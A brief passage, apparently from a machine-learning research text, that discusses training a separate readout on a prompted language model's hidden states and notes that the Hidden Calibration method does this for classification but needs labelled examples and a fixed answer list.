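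Another proposal is to keep the prompt and train a separate readout. This would suit cases where demonstrations separate the categories well but the model still gives the wrong label. Hidden Calibration already does this for classification, but it needs labelled examples and a fixed list of answers. A model that writes free text would still depend on its own output layer.
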